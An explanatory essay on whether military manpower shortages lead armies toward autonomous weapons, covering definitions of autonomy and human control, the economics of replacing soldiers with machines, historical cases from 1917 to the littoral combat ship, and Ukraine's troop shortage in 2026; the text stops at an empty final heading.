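# Manpower shortages, autonomous weapons and human control

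## What counts as a manpower shortage, an autonomous weapon and human control?

An armed force has a manpower shortage when it has fewer people than posts it says it needs to fill. One response is to give some of the work to unmanned weapons, which have nobody aboard. Most of these still have an operator who steers or supervises them from a distance, and an army can run short of operators too. It then has a reason to let the weapons do more on their own, perhaps even choose what to attack. The war between Russia and Ukraine has made this a practical problem, and countries with few young people face a slower version of it.

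Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any unmanned machine, or for one with a little software assistance. A report that a short-handed army is "turning to autonomous weapons" may therefore mean only that it has bought many remote-controlled drones.

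### Four kinds of shortage

The size of a shortage depends on the number of posts as well as the number of people. *Human vs. Machine*, an analysis on the national-security news site The Cipher Brief, reports that Ukrainian frontline units work at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. Authorised strength is the number of posts an army assigns to a unit, so an army that redesigns its brigades around drones can shrink the gap without recruiting anyone. Where people are missing, the cause may be too few births, too few people willing to serve, too many killed or wounded, or too few with the right training.

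A small birth cohort is the slowest of these and the easiest to predict. Everyone who turns 18 in 2044 will have been born by the end of 2026, so a defence ministry can count its potential recruits almost two decades ahead, although migration will change the total somewhat. It cannot increase the number of births in that cohort, but it can draw on a larger share of the population (women, older men, foreigners, reservists who stay on longer) or plan for a smaller force with more machines, which it has years to test.

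When a shortage comes from weak recruitment or desertion, the people exist but are not in uniform. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has put the number of men evading mobilisation at two million. Such a shortage can build up over months, and a government can reverse some of it in months through better pay, fixed terms of service, better commanders or harsher enforcement. Machines help only indirectly, by taking over the posts people most want to avoid.

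Battlefield losses can deplete a unit in days. The Cipher Brief describes a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. Slow evacuation adds to the losses. Wounded soldiers there now wait 24 to 72 hours, and one man lost a leg to a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat. The remedies are replacements, cover, rotation and faster evacuation, or sending a machine to the places where people keep dying, and none of these depends on a ten-year procurement plan.

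That brigade also had a shortage of trained specialists, which can happen even in an army with plenty of soldiers, because a rifleman cannot replace a dead pilot without training. How long the shortage lasts depends on how long training takes, and that can change quickly. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, where they had once needed many hours of flying. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the drones, and the figure covers handling the drone rather than everything a crew has to know. Still, it suggests that software can relieve a shortage of specialists by making their job easier to learn, while people continue to do it.

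### One drone sortie, stage by stage

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without any infantry. They used dozens of unmanned ground vehicles, some carrying machine guns, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap attack drones that a pilot flies using the drone's own camera. CSIS describes the attack as the first fully unmanned operation, and adds that people were steering the machines by hand from elsewhere. Remote control of this kind takes soldiers out of danger but still requires people to do their work.

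Autonomy means that the machine does some of that work, and a weapon can be autonomous in some functions but not others. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person picks its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but cannot move or fire on its own. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of a mission the software performs than whether a weapon "is autonomous". For example, a crew might send a single FPV drone against a vehicle behind the enemy's line.

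Launch requires the most people. A later CSIS paper, *Defining Autonomy*, counts three to six people for one FPV drone to hit one target: a pilot for each drone in the package, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software can manage take-off, but someone still has to attach the explosive and bring the drone to the launch point.

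While the drone is in transit, the pilot usually steers it over a radio link. Hills, distance or jamming (blocking the radio or satellite signals that the drone depends on) can cut that link, and most drones then crash or drift away. Navigation software can keep the drone on course without a pilot or satellite positioning.

The next step is the search, in which a person scans the video for a vehicle or recognition software marks likely ones. According to the earlier CSIS study, the range at which such software recognises targets has increased from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat, and up to two in good conditions. Some of the searching may happen before take-off. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can pick out as many as 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and that people then check them and decide which are worth striking.

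Somebody or something must now choose the target. On most sorties today a person does.

For the final approach, the crew may use terminal guidance, software that steers the drone to a target a person has already chosen. Pilots lose many drones at this stage because the link tends to fail as the drone descends. CSIS puts the success rate at 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous navigation and 10 to 20 percent for those without it, where success means a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular part of a tank.

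The last step is to check the damage. Because the FPV drone has destroyed itself, the crew needs another camera, often on a reconnaissance drone overhead. A person or an image-analysis program can judge whether the vehicle is out of action. If it is not, the sequence may start again.

Of these stages, only target selection determines whether the drone is an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (quoted by DefenseScoop in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A drone that flies itself, recognises vehicles and steers its own dive does not meet this definition if a person picked the vehicle. American policy calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. A bill in the U.S. Congress would keep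 that label even for weapons that acquire, track and identify possible targets by themselves and then point them out to the operator.

However, choosing a target can involve several decisions. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set how close a match has to be. After launch, the Harpy circles over an area, compares the signals it receives with the library, and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The machine therefore chooses the particular object to attack from a type that people have chosen. Sari argues that choosing the type cannot replace choosing the object, because someone can know that rocket launchers are military targets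 without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a civilian vehicle.

Some cases fall in between and are hard to classify. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation. Aerial reconnaissance spotted the formation 20 minutes before the launch, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a person selected.

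In early September 2026, states meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons that draws a similar line. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished between a particular formation that people have identified and a class of targets within which the system finds its own. A weapon can still fit the description if people have named only the class. The chair also stressed that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The description binds nobody so far. In November the states agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment to restrict these weapons, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

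Defining autonomous weapons by their capability affects any count of them. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. The Altius therefore seems to count as an autonomous weapon if the test is what it can do, but not if the test is how it is actually used. An army could start using such a drone autonomously just by changing an order or a setting, and outsiders might not find out.

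### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for human control describes where a person stands in relation to the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack once the weapon is on its way. On the FPV sortie, the work might divide like this:

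| Stage | In the loop, flown by hand | In the loop, with software | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| Transit | Pilot | Software | Software | Software |
| Search | Pilot | Software suggests targets | Software | Software |
| Choice of target | Person | Person approves each one | Software, unless a supervisor stops it | Software, within limits from before launch |
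| Final approach | Pilot | Software | Software, unless a supervisor stops it | Software |
| Damage check | Person | Person or software | Person or software | Person or software |

An on-the-loop drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because it will attack if the supervisor does nothing. The Congressional Research Service makes this slightly less clear by treating the definition as another name for "human out of the loop". The supervisor also needs a working link to the drone. If jamming cuts the link halfway through the sortie and the drone carries on, the human is then out of the loop. Losing the link matters less with terminal guidance, since the operator has already chosen the target, but the operator can no longer call off the dive if a bus pulls up beside it.

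It is hard to say how many out-of-the-loop weapons are in use. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent. It says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that the V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The count depends partly on the definition used. The paper's definition requires a machine to take a goal and work out its own route, target and method of attack. The Harpy does much less than that, but has arguably met the Pentagon's definition since the early 1990s.

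Knowing which of these positions a person holds isn't enough to know whether they make any difference. Suppose a drone finds a truck and an operator must approve the strike. An operator with a clear picture, half a minute to look for civilians nearby and a working link for sending a refusal has meaningful human control, which is the information, time and power to change the outcome. Another operator, who gets a blurred still and two seconds to decide, with forty more requests waiting, is equally "in the loop", but the approval is a formality. Firlej and Taeihagh quote the American delegation's statement at the UN talks that an operator who presses the button by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

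The Americans have argued against the word "control" and prefer "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither term has an agreed definition. Part of the dispute is over how much of the control or judgment can happen in advance. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust its performance. People have only indirect control over an out-of-the-loop sortie. They can limit the area, the flying time and the class of target, and test the software beforehand, but they cannot react to anything the drone meets on the way.

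### The argument in two steps

According to the argument that a lack of people erodes human control, a shortage of soldiers leads armies to use unmanned weapons, and a shortage of operators then leads them to use autonomous ones. Writers often treat these two steps as one. The Cipher Brief, for instance, says that danger and severe manpower shortages are pushing Ukraine toward autonomous weapons, and cites Fedorov's wish to "remove UAV operators from the battlefield". But his near-term goal is to let operators fly their drones from anywhere in the country, which would save operators' lives but require about as many of them as before. Only his ultimate objective, full autonomy, would remove the need for a pilot.

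A manpower shortage does not always lead an army to replace soldiers with machines. The army may find people elsewhere, or hold less ground so that it needs fewer of them. It may buy drones because an attack drone can cost as little as $400, and would have done so even with enough soldiers. The machines may also fail to reduce the number of soldiers needed if each one requires a crew of three to six.

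An army can replace soldiers with robots without making the robots autonomous. In the attack at Lyptsi, robots went in instead of infantry, but people still steered them. An army short of pilots can train more of them, give each one several drones, or automate only terminal guidance. Armies can also adopt autonomy without a shortage. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, and The Cipher Brief gives speed as the reason. A fully staffed air-defence unit would have the same difficulty, because adding operators does not enable any of them to react in a fraction of a second.

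Another reason to doubt that a shortage of operators leads directly to autonomous weapons is that choosing the target probably takes only a few seconds of a single FPV sortie. The pilot spends most of the sortie flying and searching, so an army that wanted only to save labour would automate the flying first and could leave the choice of target to a person with little extra work. Leaving that choice to a person becomes harder when one person has many drones in the air and requests for approval pile up.

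## Why does a lack of soldiers lead armies to machines, and when has it done so before?

An army that cannot find enough soldiers has reason to pay more for anything that does a soldier's work. Economists call replacing people with equipment the substitution of capital for labour, and farms and factories have done it for centuries. Armies have done it too, but less often than one might expect, because most machines still need soldiers to run them.

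### When a machine costs less than a soldier

Imagine an army that has to watch a border post day and night. With shifts, leave and sickness, the post takes five soldiers. A mast with cameras could do the watching for $250,000 a year (South Korea's sentry guns do a similar job with a weapon attached), but somebody still has to look at the screens and repair the mast. The yearly cost of the post then depends on what a soldier costs and on how many soldiers the mast needs:

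| Cost of one soldier | Five soldiers, no mast | Mast and one soldier | Mast and four soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| $90,000 | $450,000 | $340,000 | $610,000 |
| $300,000 | $1,500,000 | $550,000 | $1,450,000 |

The army keeps its soldiers if each costs $50,000 a year, but at $90,000 it buys the mast that needs one soldier, which frees four people for other work. More generally, a machine that costs P a year, replaces n soldiers and needs k soldiers to run it saves money once a soldier costs more than P / (n − k) a year. That threshold is $62,500 for a mast that needs one soldier and $250,000 for a mast that needs four. A mast that needs five frees nobody, so it never saves money, however expensive soldiers become.

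An army's incentive to replace a soldier with a machine depends on the soldier's total value to it, which can be far higher than the pay. That total includes spending on recruitment, training and pensions, the work a conscript would otherwise do in a factory, and the value a government places on avoiding a death. Even though conscripts add little to a military budget, an army that has run out of them may value the next one at almost any sum, because no amount of money can produce a trained 20-year-old within a week.

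However much soldiers cost, an army can't replace them in tasks that no machine can do. Suppose that 40 of the army's 100 posts are checkpoints, where soldiers search cars and question drivers. Those checkpoints still need 200 soldiers. Masts on the other 60 posts cut the total from 500 soldiers to 260, and more masts would not reduce it further.

In slides published by the research company NSI (2020), the political scientist Erik Gartzke attributes this limit to armies' need for people who can think on the battlefield, which means they cannot take everyone off it. He also asks what happens when machines start to replace "brain power" as well as muscle. Better software could let machines handle some checkpoints that they cannot handle now, and an army might then buy more machines even if soldiers had become no scarcer.

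### What the statistics show

The best statistical evidence that scarce labour leads to automation comes from factories. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) starts from a model in which a firm automates a task if the technology exists and W / A is greater than P, where W is the wage, A is a worker's productivity relative to a machine's, and P is the cost of renting the machine. (The same rule applies to the sentry post, with the machine's own crew added.) As a population ages, people aged 21 to 55, who do most manual production work, become scarce. Their wage rises, so firms automate more tasks.

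To check this, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the growth in industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the expected change, from 1990 to 2025, in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. A 10 percentage point increase in this ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, while the average increase in robots over the period was about three per thousand. Ageing alone explained about 35 percent of the variation between countries.

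The causation behind this correlation could run the other way, for example if robots discouraged immigration and so made a country older. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the ageing that birth rates from 1950 to 1985 would predict, and saw a very similar pattern. They also found no effect of ageing on the use of computers or manual machine tools, which mostly help workers rather than replace them. This makes it less likely that ageing countries buy more technology of every kind.

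None of these data are military. Firms have to pay roughly the market wage, while a state can conscript people for less. A welding robot repeats the same movement and doesn't have to work under fire. The robot regressions also leave out Russia and Japan, because the way robots were counted there changed. The study is good evidence that a shortage of manual workers leads firms to automate where they can, but an army might behave quite differently.

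One of its findings probably does apply to weapons. Countries that aged quickly also patented and exported more automation technology, which then spread to the rest of the world. Similarly, an army with plenty of recruits might buy a machine that a short-handed army developed. A study that compared each army's recruitment with its own purchases would miss this effect of another army's shortage.

Employers can also change the task to suit the machine. After the United States excluded the Mexican seasonal workers known as braceros, American farms adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise, according to a study by Clemens and colleagues cited by Acemoglu and Restrepo. An army short of infantry might likewise plan for a kind of war that requires little infantry.

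Researchers often look at an army's mechanisation, roughly the number of armoured vehicles per soldier. *The Army You Have* (Sechser and Saunders, 2010) studied what determined mechanisation between 1979 and 2001. The vehicles of that period had crews, so the study cannot show why armies buy unmanned weapons. A higher ratio also does not necessarily mean that an army has replaced soldiers with machines, since the ratio rises whether the army buys tanks or only dismisses infantry.

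Dismissing soldiers affects what an army can do afterwards. In 2014 the United States planned to cut its Army's manpower by a large amount. Saunders and Sechser (2014) wrote in *The new defense budget may change less than you think* that the smaller force would be ready for a conventional war but too small for long occupations like those in Iraq and Afghanistan. Tanks can replace some soldiers in a battle between armies, but they are much less useful for keeping order in a town.

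### The political cost of a soldier's death

A government with plenty of soldiers can still be short of soldiers it is willing to lose. It then treats each soldier as scarcer, which gives democracies in particular a motive to buy machines. *Bear Any Burden*, an article on how democracies limit their losses in war, lists four methods: building up more military capability than other states in wartime, joining stronger coalitions, choosing battlefield strategies that keep their own deaths low, and fighting far from home. Machines help with some of these, but an ally's infantry can also keep a democracy's losses down.

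The political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that voters on middle incomes will favour a force with a lot of equipment and few soldiers. Such a force is unlikely to need their children, and richer people pay most of the taxes that fund it. The average voter therefore bears little of the burden of a war, even one that is very expensive for the country, and is more willing to support it.

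Polls from the Vietnam War suggest that casualties troubled Americans more than the financial cost did. In July 1967, 31 percent of Americans polled said casualties or killing troubled them most about the war, while 7 percent said rising cost. In March 1968, just after the heavy losses of the Tet offensive, 44 percent named American casualties and 7 percent named the financial cost.

Caverley tested the wider theory with opinion surveys and with case studies of Britain in the nineteenth century, the United States in Vietnam and Israel in southern Lebanon. The surveys cover several democracies and also appear in *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism*. In Israel, people of lower socioeconomic status were more willing to use force, as the theory predicts. But Israelis think about security far more than most voters do, so it is hard to know how far this result applies elsewhere.

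Reviewers admired the evidence more than the causal explanation. In the review collection *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016), David Lake points out that the underlying theory, in which poorer voters make the rich pay for public spending, has done badly in tests on taxes and welfare. Elizabeth Saunders, who also co-wrote the mechanisation study, objects that most voters don't follow foreign policy closely and that their answers may only repeat what leaders have told them.

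Contractors also influence which machines the military keeps, according to Christopher Coyne. Members of the Air Force suggested ending the Global Hawk Block 30, a large unmanned aircraft, but its maker, Northrop Grumman, used lobbyists and political connections to keep the program going. The military can therefore end up with unmanned aircraft for reasons unrelated to a lack of people.

Caverley's evidence concerns aircraft, artillery and armour, all of which have people aboard or close by. It supports the idea that a wish to avoid casualties is a reason to buy these weapons, but not that it is a reason to make weapons autonomous, because a remotely piloted drone keeps soldiers as safe as an autonomous one.

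Governments can also protect their own citizens by recruiting other people to fight. During the Algerian war, France kept its conscripts away from most of the fighting by recruiting Algerians, who made up 90 percent of the units that policed the countryside. By Caverley's figures, France increased its force from 180,000 troops at the end of 1955 to 450,000 in 1957, while yearly spending on the war rose from $137 million to $1.1 billion. Spending per soldier roughly tripled, which looks like a substitution of machines for soldiers as well.

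If machines do reduce the number of lives lost in war, armies may end up with more to do. Gartzke, in *Blood and robots* (2019), expects conflict to become more frequent to the extent that replacing people with machines lowers the cost of fighting. Sauer and Schörnig, in *Killer Drones* (2020), think unmanned weapons appeal to democracies for much the same reasons that are supposed to make democracies peaceful, and that relying on these weapons may make democracies more prone to war. An army that needs fewer soldiers for each mission but takes on more missions could be as short of people as before.

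### Tanks and the infantry crisis of 1917 and 1918

In the spring of 1917, after a failed offensive, soldiers in about half of France's divisions refused to attack. France still had millions of men in uniform, but too few who would walk into machine-gun fire again. Philippe Pétain, who took command in May, told his army that he would wait for the tanks and the Americans.

France relied on the Renault FT, a light tank with a crew of two, compared with six or more in its earlier tanks. Renault and other firms built roughly 3,000 by the end of the war. In July 1918, several hundred French tanks took part in a counter-attack near Soissons that forced the Germans to retreat. Two American divisions fought in the same attack, and by November about two million American soldiers had reached France. Pétain had been waiting for both tanks and American troops, and he got both, so the French recovery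 is weak evidence that tanks alone can make up for missing infantry.

In Britain, building and crewing tanks took men the infantry also needed. The army asked for 615,000 men for 1918, but a cabinet committee offered it 100,000 who were fit for the front and ranked the navy, shipbuilding, and aircraft and tank production above the army's needs. Most British divisions went from twelve infantry battalions to nine that winter. A tank eased the shortage only if it saved more infantrymen than the number of men needed to build, crew and repair it.

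At Amiens on 8 August 1918 the British attacked with more than 400 fighting tanks and broke through the German front. The next day 145 were fit for action, and by 12 August only six were. German guns had knocked out some, others had broken down, and fumes and heat had exhausted the crews. The Tank Corps ran large workshops behind the front, where Chinese labourers worked alongside its own mechanics. British Empire forces still suffered more than 300,000 casualties between Amiens and the armistice, most of them in the infantry.

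British engineers began work on the tank in 1915, when the army had plenty of volunteers, because infantry could not get through barbed wire and across trenches under fire. A shortage of men came later and gave generals another reason to want tanks. By 1918 Germany was desperately short of soldiers, yet it built only about 20 tanks of its own design, each with a crew of around 18. It lacked spare steel and factory capacity, and had put other weapons first.

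### Forts, shells and missing infantry

The United States had no such shortage after the war, and branches of its army resisted giving up people for machines. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Modernization and Readiness Study*, the infantry and cavalry both refused to give manpower and money to the experimental Mechanized Force, and the Army disbanded it in 1931. The Army then told each branch to mechanise on its own with a small budget, but reversed that decision seven years later.

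France could see a shortage coming two decades ahead. Its births had fallen by almost half during the First World War, so only about half the usual number of men reached military age each year in the late 1930s, which the French called the hollow years. From around 1930 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of concrete forts and gun turrets along the German border, partly so that fewer soldiers could defend the border. In 1935 it also lengthened military service from one year to two.

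France built the Maginot Line partly because it was short of soldiers, but also to protect industry in the north-east and give the army time to mobilise. In 1940 the main German attack came through the Ardennes, beyond the strongest part of the line. The forts largely did the job they were built for, but they could not be moved to where the army needed soldiers.

Britain faced a more sudden shortage in the summer of 1944, when, after five years of war, it was running out of trained infantry replacements in Normandy. In August the army broke up the 59th Division to fill gaps in others, and it retrained anti-aircraft gunners as infantrymen. General Bernard Montgomery responded on the battlefield by using artillery and bombers as heavily as possible before sending men forward. The memory of the First World War also influenced this approach, since few British commanders wanted to repeat the Somme.

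In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British came close to openly sacrificing machines to save men. They had many spare tanks and few spare infantrymen, so they attacked east of Caen with three armoured divisions after a huge air bombardment. They gained several miles but lost hundreds of tanks, many of them later repaired, and several thousand men were killed, wounded or missing. The attack also kept German armour away from the Americans, who broke out further west a week later. But clearing villages and anti-tank guns required infantry, and the tanks had too little with them.

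Firepower still required many soldiers. Gunners outnumbered infantrymen in the British army group in Normandy, and drivers had to bring up their shells. Gunners and drivers were much less likely to die than riflemen, so relying on firepower made sense for an army that could not replace its dead. It reduced casualties more than it reduced the number of people in uniform. The bombing of Caen also killed hundreds of French civilians, and the rubble then slowed the British advance.

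### The sensor barrier in Laos

The United States had conscription in the 1960s and, by 1969, more than half a million troops in South Vietnam. But it lacked soldiers it could openly send into Laos, an officially neutral country through which North Vietnam moved men and supplies along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. In 1966 scientists advising the Pentagon proposed a barrier of sensors. Defence secretary Robert McNamara, who had come to doubt the value of bombing North Vietnam, adopted the plan.

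From late 1967, American aircraft dropped microphones and vibration sensors along the trail, some of them disguised as plants. Passing trucks set off several sensors in turn. An aircraft circling above relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where computers and analysts worked out the trucks' direction and speed. Controllers sent strike aircraft to where the trucks should be when the aircraft arrived. The system automated much of the watching, while people interpreted the signals and ordered the attacks.

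The sensor system also created a good deal of work. The sensors' batteries ran down, so aircrews had to keep dropping new ones. The Air Force bought small planes that could fly without pilots to relay the signals, but flew them with pilots aboard. A companion barrier inside South Vietnam required Marines to build and hold strongpoints within range of North Vietnamese artillery, and the military never finished it.

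It is hard to establish how well the system worked, because pilots attacked at night and rarely saw the result. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed so many trucks that intelligence analysts doubted North Vietnam had ever owned that many. North Vietnamese soldiers removed sensors or set them off with decoys. The bombing certainly caused losses on the trail, but supplies kept coming, and in the spring of 1972 North Vietnam launched an invasion that included tanks brought down the trail. The sensors did better at Khe Sanh in 1968, where Marines already held the ground and the sensors helped the surrounded garrison aim its artillery.

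In a speech in October 1969, General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff and former commander of American forces in Vietnam, described a future battlefield on which sensors, computers and automated fire control would find and hit the enemy almost at once. The Army would then have less need of large forces to pin the enemy down. He thought this could be no more than ten years away, and said Americans would welcome technology that would "replace wherever possible the man with the machine".

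American soldiers did become more expensive soon afterwards. Congress roughly doubled recruits' basic pay in 1971, and conscription ended in 1973. The Army shrank and bought better tanks and helicopters, as the substitution argument predicts, but it was also turning back to the Soviet threat in Europe and would have wanted the new equipment for that anyway. The automated battlefield had not arrived by 1979. In 1980 General Edward Meyer, by then the Army's chief of staff, warned Congress of a "hollow Army" whose units at home lacked people.

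Caverley uses Vietnam as his main example of a small war fought with too much equipment. In *The Myth of Military Myopia* (2009), he argues that heavy firepower is poorly suited to fighting insurgents, and that the United States persisted with it because the average voter did not bear the full cost. Despite the heavy use of equipment, more than 47,000 Americans died in combat, as Caverley notes in the book's *Conclusion*. He opens *Vietnam and the American way of small war* with a passage in which Maxwell Taylor, one of the architects of American strategy, looks back on the "vast resources" the country had committed and judges the power they produced to be relatively small.

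### Smaller crews at sea

Replacing people seems much easier on a warship, because many of the crew stand watch over engines, pumps and gauges, and sensors can do much of that work. In the mid-1990s the U.S. Navy fitted the cruiser Yorktown with new computers and cut its crew by roughly a tenth. In 1997 a crew member entered a zero in a database, the software tried to divide by it, and the failure left the ship without propulsion for hours. In the early 2000s the Navy still reduced the crews of existing ships, under a policy called optimal manning, and designed new ships for very few sailors.

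The Navy's main motive for the policy was the cost of sailors, whose pay and benefits are a large part of a ship's lifetime cost. Recruitment had been difficult in the late 1990s, but the Navy was not running out of people. The policy is therefore a fairly clean test of the price argument, since no battle complicated the result.

The Navy took the policy furthest with the littoral combat ship, a small vessel for coastal waters. It planned a core crew of 40, with separate teams for the helicopter and the mission equipment. The sailors could not do all the maintenance, so contractors did much of it in port. Crews on early deployments were short of sleep. The Navy raised the core crew to 50 and, after a review in 2016, to about 70, partly by merging it with the mission team.

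The Navy began putting sailors back on older ships in the 2010s. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that maintenance backlogs and operating costs had grown during the years of reduced crews. Both kept growing for most types of ship after the policy ended, so small crews cannot have been the only cause. The auditors also cited a 2014 Navy study that found sailors were on duty 108 hours a week, compared with a standard of about 80.

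The Navy's planners counted the watches that a computer could take over, but paid less attention to cleaning, painting, small repairs, training and firefighting, which require extra sailors. On the littoral combat ship, the Navy ended up paying contractors to do work that a larger crew would have done.

### Where the work goes

The Tank Corps' workshops, the gunners in Normandy and the contractors in American ports all did work that an army or navy had taken on so that it would need fewer people at the front or on deck. Much the same is true of the large crews behind a Reaper drone. How much this helps depends on the kind of shortage. An army that is losing infantry faster than it can train them gains a lot by moving people to a workshop where they will probably survive, even if the total number of people it needs stays the same. An army with too few 18-year-olds gains much less, unless the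 workshop can employ people it would not send to the front, such as civilians, older workers or the citizens of an ally.

The new jobs also need different skills. A tank mechanic or a sensor analyst takes longer to train than a rifleman, and civilian employers want the same people. An army can therefore turn a shortage of infantry into a shortage of technicians, which may be smaller but harder to fix quickly.

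In most of these cases, the machine already existed or was being developed for other reasons before the shortage became serious. The shortage then affected how many the army ordered and how much it was prepared to risk on them. But it did not give Germany the steel it lacked in 1918, or make tanks good at clearing villages. The armies also kept looking for people while they bought machines: Pétain waited for the Americans, France lengthened conscription, and Britain turned anti-aircraft gunners into infantrymen.

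## What has the shortage of soldiers changed in the war between Russia and Ukraine?

Ukraine has been short of soldiers since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Like armies in earlier wars, it has both looked for more soldiers and bought machines. Drones now carry out most of its strikes, and ground robots bring much of the food and ammunition to the front. Operators steer nearly all of these machines remotely, and infantry still has to clear and hold ground.

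### How many soldiers are missing

In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, told CNN that roughly 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and another two million men were evading mobilisation. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026), which cites the interview, reports that analysts put the total shortfall at 300,000 people. Some frontline units had only 30 percent of their authorised strength that winter, when 50 to 60 percent was more usual. In some sectors, no more than 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of front.

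The shortage had hardly eased by the autumn. *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 October carried by ABC News, describes some units as still at half strength. Ukraine's armed forces officially number about one million, but only a small fraction of them serve at the front. "There just are not enough people," an official at the defence ministry said. The country has about 6.8 million men aged 25 to 59, including wounded veterans and others who cannot serve.

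Yet the 200,000 absent soldiers would fill two thirds of the estimated gap if they came back. Fedir Venislavsky, a member of parliament, has said that about 30,000 people join the forces each month, according to UNN's *MP reveals monthly influx into the Armed Forces*. At that rate Ukraine would take in 360,000 people a year, more than the shortfall. The shortfall persists, so casualties, desertion and discharges must be removing people about as fast as they arrive, unless the number of posts has also grown. Ukraine has few young men and does not mobilise those under 25, but much of its shortage comes from people refusing to serve or to stay.

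The government has therefore tried to make service more bearable. In June 2026 Fedorov introduced contracts with higher pay for infantry and a fixed end date. Soldiers who complete one get six months away from duty, as The Irish Times reported in *Ukraine’s army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky replaced Fedorov with Yevhenii Khmara in July, and Khmara has said he wants to continue Fedorov's plan to build fewer but stronger units. Leadership seems to matter a good deal. The 53rd Mechanised Brigade was recording up to 380 absences without leave a month when a new commander took over in spring 2026, and recruitment and retention then improved, according to NV's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (2026).

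Some politicians want to draft women. Oleksii Reznikov, a former defence minister, argued in August 2026 that this would double the pool at once, and parliament replied that nobody was considering it. More than 75,000 women already work in the armed forces, about 55,000 of them as military personnel. Most serve in medicine, logistics, analysis and drone operations, while the worst shortage is in infantry and assault units, according to the analyst Viktor Kevliuk in *Can women solve Ukraine's manpower problem?* (Hodunova, 2026). Women could free men in rear posts for the front, but Kevliuk points out that many of those men have health conditions that legally bar them from combat units. Many people who cannot serve in an assault company can still serve in a drone crew.

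### The reasons Ukrainians give for the machines

Ukrainian officers and officials regularly link the machines to the shortage of soldiers. In dozens of interviews with CSIS, officials and manufacturers described removing soldiers from direct combat as the military's central objective. CSIS calls this an "existential necessity" because Russia has far more troops and Ukraine has limited people, training capacity and time. CSIS found that commanders already bought and deployed equipment with this goal in mind, although Ukraine had not written it into a formal strategy.

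In *A new Ukrainian heavy brigade is getting whatever tanks are left over* (2026), the military journalist David Axe calls shortages "arguably the main driver" of Ukraine's robotics and drone strategy. He means shortages of tanks as well as troops, so some of the drones are making up for missing equipment. One commander told reporters, "We don't have infantry. We do drones. We kill with drones." Other commanders told Reuters in the autumn of 2026 that combining aerial drones with ground robots could help with the troop deficit.

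The defence ministry's announcements are mostly about saving lives. When the ministry reported its 100,000th ground-robot mission of 2026, Khmara stressed the lives and health of service members and did not mention recruitment. For an army in Ukraine's position, protecting soldiers and filling posts are largely the same goal, since it has to replace every soldier it loses. If recruitment recovered, an army that only wanted to fill posts might buy fewer robots, while one that wanted to protect its soldiers would keep buying them.

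### Strikes and supply

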